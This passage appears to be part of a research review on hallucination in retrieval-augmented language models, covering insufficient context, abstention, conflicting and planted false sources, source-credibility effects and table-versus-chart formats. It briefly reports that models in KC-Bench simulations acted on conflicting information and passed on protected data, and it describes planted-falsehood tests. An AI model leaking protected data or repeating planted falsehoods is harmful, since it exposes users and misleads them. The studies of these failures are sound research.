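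The argument about grading applies fully here. If the search finds nothing useful and the benchmark gives zero points for abstaining, guessing still has the higher expected score. Several of the document tests described earlier also count refusals as errors. Better search would fail less often, but it would not eliminate failures, since some questions have no published answer.

### Sufficient and insufficient documents

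*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between errors that occur because the context lacks the answer and errors that occur even though the context contains it. In the paper, a context is sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. The answer need not be true, so a document with a wrong date can be sufficient for a question about that date. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

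A source can be highly relevant to a question without containing the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question that says the "404" web error was named after a room at a famous laboratory and asks which laboratory. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory.

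Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. If a document says only that Ali lives in Paris, a model cannot tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the document adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, the model can tell that he lives in France.

To label questions at scale, Joren and colleagues first judged 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of those labels. It was not given the correct answer, so a working system could run the same check before replying. Searching the text for the correct answer's wording, which requires having the answer in advance, matched 81% of the labels.

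The next table shows how five models did on the human-labelled questions. An answer counts as wrong if it does not match the reference answer. The study therefore measures factuality, and a matching answer that a model recalls from its parameters counts as correct even though the documents do not support it.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
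|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 63 questions had sufficient context and 52 did not, so one answer changes a rate by nearly two percentage points. The increase in wrong answers without sufficient context is large for Claude (from 2 to 19) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 9 to 21). GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers in each group, so its two rates are not meaningfully different.

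Joren and colleagues then used the automatic rater on 1,452 questions from three public datasets. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required combining several facts. Insufficient contexts were common. In MuSiQue, which supplies the supporting paragraphs with each question, the rater judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Some questions may rely on a link that the paragraphs don't state, and the rater makes mistakes.

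The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes the model's parameters contained the answer or supplied a missing link. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. A system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. That may be the right choice when a user wants to know only what the documents contain, but it is a serious drawback when the user wants the true answer from any source.

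### Does adding documents make models overconfident?

Models abstain less often when they are given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may raise a model's confidence.

A fall in abstention can be appropriate, because the documents often contain the answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. About 77% of those questions had sufficient context, so a perfect reader would abstain on at most about 23%. Gemini's rate of 18.6% is not far below that.

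Rashtchian and Juan provide evidence for the overconfidence explanation. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may be harder.

Mistral 7B's results with and without retrieved text can be compared directly because they cover the same questions. With retrieved text, its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, another of the three datasets, its rate of wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Retrieval can therefore reduce both abstention and error overall, even if it increases error on questions the documents do not answer.

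A partly relevant passage could increase error because it makes the model more likely to give a fluent, specific answer on the passage's topic, even if the passage doesn't contain that answer. For example, a user might ask who will build Arden's buses when the documents give only the town, the number of buses and the price. The name of a well-known manufacturer would fit with those details, and the accurate figures around it would make it look as if it came from the documents.

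*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes this type of failure as treating weak or missing support as sufficient. This description is useful but does not show what happens inside a model. *NOVA* (2026) reports an average calibration error above 0.4 when four models stated their confidence in answers based on retrieved passages. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model that claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time would have an error of 0.4. The measure also counts underconfidence, so this result alone does not show that documents make models too confident.

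Overconfidence would also weaken the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose, because a penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if the model's confidence is low when it guesses. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, but a related passage raises the model's own estimate to 80%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the model's estimate gives an expected score of 0.2, so answering appears worthwhile. The true expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.4.

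### Selective answering

Joren and colleagues tried to improve that recognition with a system outside the model. It uses a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict whether an answer is wrong, based on the model's own estimate that the answer is right and a smaller model's label of whether the context is sufficient. The system withholds the answer if the predicted risk is above a limit, which the operator can set lower for medical questions than for less serious ones.

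Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own estimate raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over five points when the system answered about 70% of questions. At that rate, a five-point gain means three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. The gain exceeded ten points for Gemma on the same dataset, but only when the system answered few questions. The label made no difference on MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time.

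Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren's team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with 400 of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The resulting models abstained on only about 2% of test questions, compared with 11.8% before fine-tuning, and their wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. A version trained on the original answers never abstained. The 1,600 examples with answers seem to have influenced the model more than the 400 with "I don't know". The team found the training unstable and tried it on only one small model, so better methods might succeed.

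### AA-Omniscience

Current models are much better at abstaining when they have no documents. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests this with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It introduced the test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and revised it in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

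hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + unattempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The test also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Because each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 in the net score, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

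As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference implies that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, or around 57%. A model can therefore have the best net score and also a hallucination rate that looks alarming.

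Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. For example, if a model answered 10% of questions correctly and 7% wrongly and declined the rest, its rate would be 7/90, or about 8%. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters.

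Large commercial models have improved rapidly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, between 26% and 28%, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 at 17%. The October revision changed the questions, so the later fall to 4% does not measure progress precisely.

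AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts from its parameters, not whether it can combine sources. A low hallucination rate shows that a model tends to decline when it cannot recall a fact, but not how it behaves when given documents on the right subject that omit the answer. In the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted none of the FreshQA questions when it had no documents, but it gave wrong answers to 40% of the hand-labelled questions whose documents were insufficient.

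## Sources that conflict with each other or with the model's memory

When documents disagree, models most often give one version and leave out the other. Such an answer can be faithful to a source and still mislead the reader. Models also repeat errors in their source documents. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news-style passages with a planted falsehood. GPT-5.1 repeated the falsehood for 43% of questions about events before its training data ended and 92% of questions about later events.

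### Kinds of conflict and what a good answer does

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements among search results by cause, because each cause calls for a different response. It treats sources as complementary if one person could reasonably accept all their answers at once, usually because the question is ambiguous. Otherwise, it treats them as conflicting.

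| Cause | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The biggest airport differs by land area and by number of passengers | Gives each answer and what it applies to, without presenting a dispute |
| Differing opinions or research results | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Reports the disagreement and favours neither side |
| Outdated source | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Gives the latest figure and may mention the older ones |
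| Error or misinformation | One page gives the date a television season ended as its release date | Gives the correct date and ignores the error |

A document can also contradict what the model learned during training. The right answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. If they want to know what is true, the answer should ideally also mention that the document differs. Benchmarks differ in which answer they count as correct. Lai and Huang count a false answer as an error even if the passage supports it, while one task in FaithEval, an earlier benchmark, counts an answer as correct if it follows a passage that contradicts world knowledge.

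Real conflicts seem to be common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous questions. But some apparent conflicts disappear on a closer reading. Cattan's team found search extracts that dated Toyota's beginnings to 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages described different events in the company's history.

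### One-sided answers

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), an early test, uses contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. It has 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. Most of the contradictions are explicit. For example, three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse in one passage, and two in the other. The other 36% take some reasoning to detect. In one case, the first passage gives the number of survivors of the Lusitania, while the second gives only figures from which a reader can calculate a different number.

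The researchers graded answers by five models to 48 of the questions. An answer was correct only if it gave both versions and favoured neither. When the prompt only asked for an answer based on the passages, 2% to 10% of answers were correct, depending on the model. Between 81% and 94% were partly correct because they gave one version, or gave both but preferred one. Only 2% to 10% matched neither passage or blended the two versions as if they were compatible. The test therefore mostly measured one-sidedness, and its failure rate of over 90% is weak evidence of how often models invent facts.

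When asked directly, the models could often identify the contradiction, and GPT-4 identified and explained it in about 88% of cases. But when Hou's team edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 said there was no contradiction in only 44% of cases and made up a reason for one in the rest. A prompt that asks a model to look for conflicts can therefore cause a new kind of hallucination.

Cattan and colleagues tested a wider range of conflicts with real search results. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with about nine web pages each. Two annotators independently labelled the type of conflict in each question's pages and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The pages showed no conflict for 161 questions, complementary answers for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for five. The team chose questions likely to produce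 conflicts, so these proportions do not represent ordinary searches.

With an ordinary prompt, the search results supported 90% to 98% of the factual sentences that the models wrote, but only 59% to 68% of answers handled the conflict between sources correctly, so most of the failures were not fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, responded correctly in 83% of cases where the sources gave complementary answers and 74% of cases with outdated or false sources, but only 36% of cases with conflicting opinions. When opinions conflicted, it tended to give a single viewpoint, or several with a strong bias towards one. It also sometimes expressed doubt when the sources agreed. An LLM judge made these assessments and matched human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

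More recent models still write one-sided reports. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. They split the reports into claims and checked each claim against every page separately. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of claims had both a page that supported them and a page that contradicted them.

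Most standard metrics would miss this problem. In an example from Liu's team, a response gets a perfect FActScore because each of its six claims has at least one supporting document, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

The figure of 51% to 54% measures failure to acknowledge a conflict, and many of the claims may be true. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because splitting a sentence such as "A reports a benefit, but B found none" can produce two claims that each count as one-sided, even though the report is balanced. On average, only 15% to 17% of the pages for each claim contradicted it, so most claims had little or no opposition.

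### Several conflicts in one set of documents

A real search can return results for several people with the same name, along with factual errors and irrelevant pages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions about names that several people or things share, to test this combination. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, the team added up to two documents in which they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. For instance, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while an altered document gives 1998.

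A response passes only if it contains every valid answer and no wrong one. With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed on 32.6% of questions, GPT-4o mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. Failures include omissions as well as false claims, so a response that gives 1963 but omits 1956 fails, as does one that gives 1998. The share of individual answers that were wrong is closer to a hallucination rate, and for Llama it was about 31% even with the researchers' own improved method.

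Wang's team also varied the amount of misinformation. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one, two or three documents supporting the same false answer. The pass rate with a single prompt fell by 46% as the number of false documents increased. Documents with errors can be worse than no documents. On the part of FaithEval where documents contradict each other and only one answer is right, GPT-4o mini scored 31% from memory alone and 21% with the documents.

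### False text against correct memory

Lai and Huang used 3,629 questions about dated events to test how models respond when a passage conflicts with their memory. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing neither answer. Each model first answered without a passage, which showed whether it knew the fact. The main measure was the share of questions for which a model adopted the false answer from the passage, so the test measures false claims directly.

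The baseline prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. A second prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table gives the share of planted answers adopted:

| Model | Earlier events, baseline | Earlier events, told to check | Later events, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
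| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 71.6% |

The results for earlier events are more troubling than the high rates for later events. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events, so they rarely had a correct answer to set against the planted one. They could often answer the questions about earlier events. Yet even on questions that they had answered correctly without a passage, DeepSeek-V3 gave the planted answer about 63% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick about 70% (both figures are calculated from the published totals).

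Asking models to check the passage made results worse on earlier events, apparently because the prompt also told them to give the passage priority. A fluent false story can pass a check for relevance and consistency. In a comparison on 902 later questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption of the false story to about 97% in all five models tested. Adding the check lowered adoption by 2 to 17 percentage points. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each instruction.

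The checking prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about earlier events from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more. There were 186 questions that it answered correctly with either passage when it didn't have the prompt. With the prompt, it repeated the falsehood when the passage was false and declined to answer when the passage was true.

These passages had no named source, date or competing document, any of which might help a model spot an error in practice. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers and no human checked its judgments, although GPT-5.1 agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, was a year old when the results appeared.

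*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, on 238 tasks in which the model acts through software tools. No model was reliable in every setting at correcting false facts, noticing inconsistent identities and resolving conflicts between older and newer information. When models missed a conflict in the simulations, they sometimes made tool calls based on the conflicting information or passed on protected data.

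### What sways a model between sources

**Named sources.** Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, building or event, and asked which detail was right. They measured the probability of each answer with and without sources attached:

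source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

If naming a government agency as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B raised the probability of A from 50% to 65%, the preference would be 15 percentage points. Since the facts were fictional, the models could not answer from memory. The team presented every pair in both orders to control for position.

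All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one. Most ranked governments above newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had weak effects. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two details, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

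**Repetition.** Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Wang and colleagues found a related effect in a test where every question had two valid answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the pass rate with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, which the team attributes to models leaving out the answer with less support. Following the majority makes sense if the documents are independent, but several web pages may copy the same press release.

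Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, paired real web paragraphs that argued for opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Making a paragraph's relevance explicit, by adding an opening line that said it was about the question, raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had little effect or lowered the win rate.

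Models therefore seem to respond more to an authoritative name than to signs of careful work in the text. However, the two findings come from different models, and the ones Wan's team tested, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old. Both effects are easy to exploit because anyone can repeat a claim on several pages or write a page that closely matches a likely question.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of sources affects a model's response. Hou and colleagues swapped the two Wikipedia passages and got similar results for all five models. Schuster and colleagues did find position effects, and models with stronger position effects tended to show weaker source preferences. Order may matter more when a model has to pick one of two equally plausible answers than when it can write a full response.

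A model's memory can keep it from accepting a false passage, as the gap between results for earlier and later events suggests for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. Memory can also make a model ignore a passage it should follow. Hou's team noticed that GPT-4 sometimes answered from memory when the prompt asked for an answer from a single passage.

### Copying from the context and adding from memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) examines the internal workings of small Llama models to find out why they contradict accurate documents. In each layer of a model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model predicts the next token. Earlier research had identified "copying heads", attention heads that mainly copy tokens from the context, and had found that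 feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Sun and colleagues propose that hallucinations arise when the copied information gets lost and the feed-forward networks in later layers add too much stored knowledge. They defined a score for each side:

- External context score: for each attention head, take the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention, average their internal representations, and measure how similar the average is to the representation of the token being written.
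- Parametric knowledge score: for each feed-forward network, compare the model's predictions for the next token just before and just after the network adds its output. A larger change gives a higher score.

They calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the context score was higher on average in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41. In the later layers, the knowledge score was higher in hallucinated responses.

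A low context score could mean that the model attended to the wrong part of the document. To check this, the team compared the passages that received the most attention with the hallucinated statements. The model had attended to the relevant text in 77.5% of cases, according to GPT-4o. So the model usually seems to have found the right information but failed to use it.

The team also replaced the attention pattern of the top 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward networks by ten. Both interventions reduced the probability of the truthful responses by much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and networks did.

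This is good evidence that these components help the model produce text that agrees with its documents, but weaker evidence that they cause ordinary hallucinations. A tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and the team measured the probability of truthful responses, not how many false statements the model then wrote. The knowledge score can also reflect more than factual recall, because a feed-forward network can change a prediction for other reasons, such as grammar.

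Sun's team tested the cause more directly with a gentler intervention. When the two scores predicted a hallucination, the team strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks as the model wrote. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and judged the adjusted models somewhat more truthful than the originals. The scores can also detect hallucinations after the fact. Across the three Llama models tested, they rated a hallucinated response as more suspect than a truthful one 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

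All three models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the account may not hold for current systems. It also covers only cases in which the document is right. Strengthening the copying heads would probably make a model more likely to repeat the false passages in Lai and Huang's test, where the model's memory was often right.

### What remedies have achieved

Wang and colleagues tried a debate between copies of the same model. Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The copies read the summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds. A valid answer that appears in only one document therefore has a copy to represent it. The pass rates with a single prompt and with debate were:

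| Model | FaithEval: single prompt | FaithEval: debate | AmbigDocs: single prompt | AmbigDocs: debate | RAMDocs: single prompt | RAMDocs: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped a lot when the only problem was misinformation (FaithEval) or ambiguity (AmbigDocs), but it added just 2 to 6 points when both occurred together. Much of the benefit may not come from debating. On FaithEval, Llama reached 37.8% after a single round, in which the copies never saw each other's answers, and later rounds added 5.3 points. With five documents and three rounds, the method can also take 18 calls to the model instead of one.

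Telling the model what kind of conflict it faces works better. When Cattan and colleagues supplied the correct type from their annotations, the share of appropriate answers rose by 24 points on average. In practice the model has to identify the type itself, and the models they tested did so correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. Having the model predict the type before answering still raised the share of appropriate answers by about 9 points on average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly all of the gain came from questions with conflicting opinions, where the share rose from 36% to 73%. On questions without a conflict, it fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

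General instructions to watch for disagreement have had uneven results. In Hou's test, such an instruction raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 10% to 44%, mostly through gains on explicit contradictions, but raised GPT-4's only from 6% to 10%. When Liu and colleagues told the newer GPT-5.4 models to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts, the share of one-sided claims fell by less than two percentage points. For Qwen3, the most detailed instructions raised that share slightly.

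Specific feedback helped more. Liu's team had four models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, checked the answers for conflicting evidence, and asked the models to answer again with those conflicts listed. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are not, but switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. Multiple-choice answers are also much easier to correct than a report.

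Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to ignore repetition. This cut the effect of repeated claims by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original preference for more credible sources. The training makes a model more consistent, but the source it prefers can still be wrong.

Lai and Huang tried to counter false passages by warning the model in the prompt that the text might be deliberately misleading and telling it to put its own knowledge first. On earlier events, this warning restored 82% to 99% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline. The warning helped much less on later events, where the model had no knowledge to fall back on. There, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the planted answers, compared with 82% at baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. Telling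 the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge lowered adoption further, to 69%, but Lai and Huang did not test that prompt with true passages.

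## Sources that differ in format or describe different things

Few studies isolate the effect of mixing different kinds of source. Most multi-document tests use one kind at a time. Belem and colleagues, for example, kept news articles and conversations in separate sets. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed datasets for checking scientific claims and found that each typically supplied evidence in a single format. When a test mixes formats, its questions about tables usually differ from its questions about prose, so a difference in error rates could come from either the format or the questions.

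Existing controlled experiments show that many models handle the same information less accurately when it is presented as a chart or image than as text. These experiments use short questions or single claims, so the effect on a report written from mixed sources has to be inferred. The evidence on sources about different people is more direct, but it comes from older models.

### What has to line up

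A table's meaning depends on its headings, units and notes, so a model has to carry them over when it combines a number from the table with prose. Suppose the Arden budget table contains the row below, with a note that amounts are in thousands and that each budget year starts in July of the previous calendar year.

| Item | Number | 2027 | 2028 | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric buses | 36 | 11,200 | 7,200 | |

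The two amounts add up to the 18.4 million in the earlier example. A model could still go wrong in at least four ways:

| What has to match | The model writes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Units | "Arden has budgeted 18,400 for electric buses." | The amounts are in thousands. |
| Dates | "Spending on the buses starts in January 2027." | The 2027 budget year starts in July 2026. |
| Rows and columns | "The 36 buses will cost 11.2 million." | The 36 buses are the total, but 11.2 million is one year's share of the cost. |
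| Missing fields | "Arden received no grant for the buses." | An empty cell does not show whether there was a grant. |

Database records and medical results raise the same problems. A lab value needs its unit, its normal range and the time of the sample. A doctor's note written in the morning cannot be about a result that arrived that evening. With an image, the model also has to read the value. If Arden published a bar chart without printed figures, the model could easily read 11.2 million as 11 or 12 million.

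Weaker models can get the units wrong when they take figures from company reports. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed 2,406 figures from sentences in the annual reports of 453 large US companies. Models had to recover each figure from the neighbouring sentences and the report's tables, which averaged about 19 per company. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6% of the figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, GPT-4.1 89.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 37.0%. Llama often found the right number but gave the wrong scale, such as $150 for $150 million. Correcting these scale errors would have raised its accuracy to 57.7%. Some errors were milder, because an answer without the currency also counted as wrong.

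Stronger models sometimes failed to connect a sentence with the relevant table. In one case, the models had to work out the cost of a fund's 90% interest in a venture that then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price and looks reasonable from the sentence alone. But a table showed that a mortgage financed part of the purchase. An 18.1% share of the mortgage came to $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was just under $40 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the mortgage first and got the correct answer, $20.2 million.

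FAITH may make the task look easier than it is. Zhang's team kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a model could work it out, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. In a pilot, human experts agreed with 276 of 287 of these judgements. FAITH also didn't test the same facts in prose, so its results don't show how many errors the tables caused. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark based on company filings, has separate error categories for invented trends over time and for failures to combine pieces of evidence.

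### RAGTruth and the problem of empty fields

The best-known comparison of tasks is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 17,790 responses by giving six models the same 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, or wrote overviews of restaurants and bars from database records. Two people independently marked any text in each response that conflicted with the input or had no support in it, and a third reviewed large disagreements. The first two agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination in 91.8% of cases.

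The table shows the share of responses with at least one hallucination. The percentages for individual models are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions | News summaries | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 22% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 31% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 65% | 93% |
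| All six | 29% | 30% | 69% |

These models are all from 2023, so the rates are out of date. The hallucination rate was more than twice as high with structured data, but the tasks also differed in several other ways, so structured data alone may not explain the gap.

The first is how the annotators treated empty fields. Some records had the value "null" for items such as outdoor seating, and models often wrote that the business did not offer them. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because null meant unknown, but the prompt did not explain that. These cases made up 18% of all the hallucinated stretches in the overviews and 59% of GPT-4's. Without them, GPT-4 would have 145 hallucinated stretches in 1,033 overviews, so at most 14% of its overviews would contain one, down from 28%. That is still higher than its rates on the other two tasks.

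The instructions also differed. The prompt for questions let the model reply that it could not answer from the passages, while the prompt for overviews asked for 100 to 200 words with details, even when the record contained little. The overviews were longer than the other responses, but length does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 produced 0.27 hallucinated stretches per 100 words in overviews, compared with 0.06 in answers and 0.08 in news summaries. Additions that may have been true do not explain it either, since they made up about 10% of the hallucinated stretches in overviews and 29% in answers.

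The input for each overview combined a structured record with up to three customer reviews. Some errors came from the record's fields, as when a model turned "takeout: true" into takeout and delivery. Others came from the reviews. One customer had trouble finding a table because the restaurant was always crowded, and the model wrote that the restaurant was in a crowded area. Niu's team blames inconsistent handling of the structured data, especially times and attributes, for many of the errors. That seems right, but a test of format would require rewriting the same records as sentences and asking for the same overviews, which nobody did.

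The original annotators also missed some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes revised labels that differ from the originals in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the revised labels include at least one hallucination where the originals had none. In one example, the source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 of them passengers and five crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". About a quarter of the newly marked passages were errors of number or logic like this one.

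Tamber and colleagues later reused RAGTruth's three tasks to test newer models, but left out inputs on which none of the six original models had hallucinated. The remaining inputs are harder, so the newer hallucination rates can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

### The same information in two formats

Ho's team presented the same information in different formats. They gave 12 open-weight models a scientific claim with a table, a chart of the same data, or both, and asked whether the data supported or refuted the claim. The first set had 162 claims from published papers, each with four styles of chart. The second had 152 claims that researchers wrote about 76 charts. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and refuted claims.

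| Model | Published claims: table | Chart (average of four styles) | Both | Written claims: table | Chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3 38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68.8 | 52.5 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

Eleven of the 12 models did better with tables than with charts on each set. Two master's students judged 50 of the published claims. The one using tables scored 94 and the one using charts scored 96, so the charts seem to have been readable, at least to people. For the strongest models, the gap between tables and charts was much smaller on the second set than on the first, so its size depends a lot on the charts and claims.

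Testing models with both formats comes closest to how they work with mixed sources. In each set, adding the chart to the table lowered the scores of six of the 12 models, even though the chart did not contradict the table. The larger Qwen and InternVL models improved. Whether a second format helps or distracts a model seems to depend on whether the model can read it.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture. They counted only questions that a model could transcribe perfectly from the image, so that misread letters would not affect the result. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer in all three versions 90.7% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 90.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 54.3%, and the smallest DeepSeek model 6.6%. On one set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was right 79%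 of the time with text, 60% with the mixture and 51% with images. GPT-5 mini stayed between 94% and 95%.

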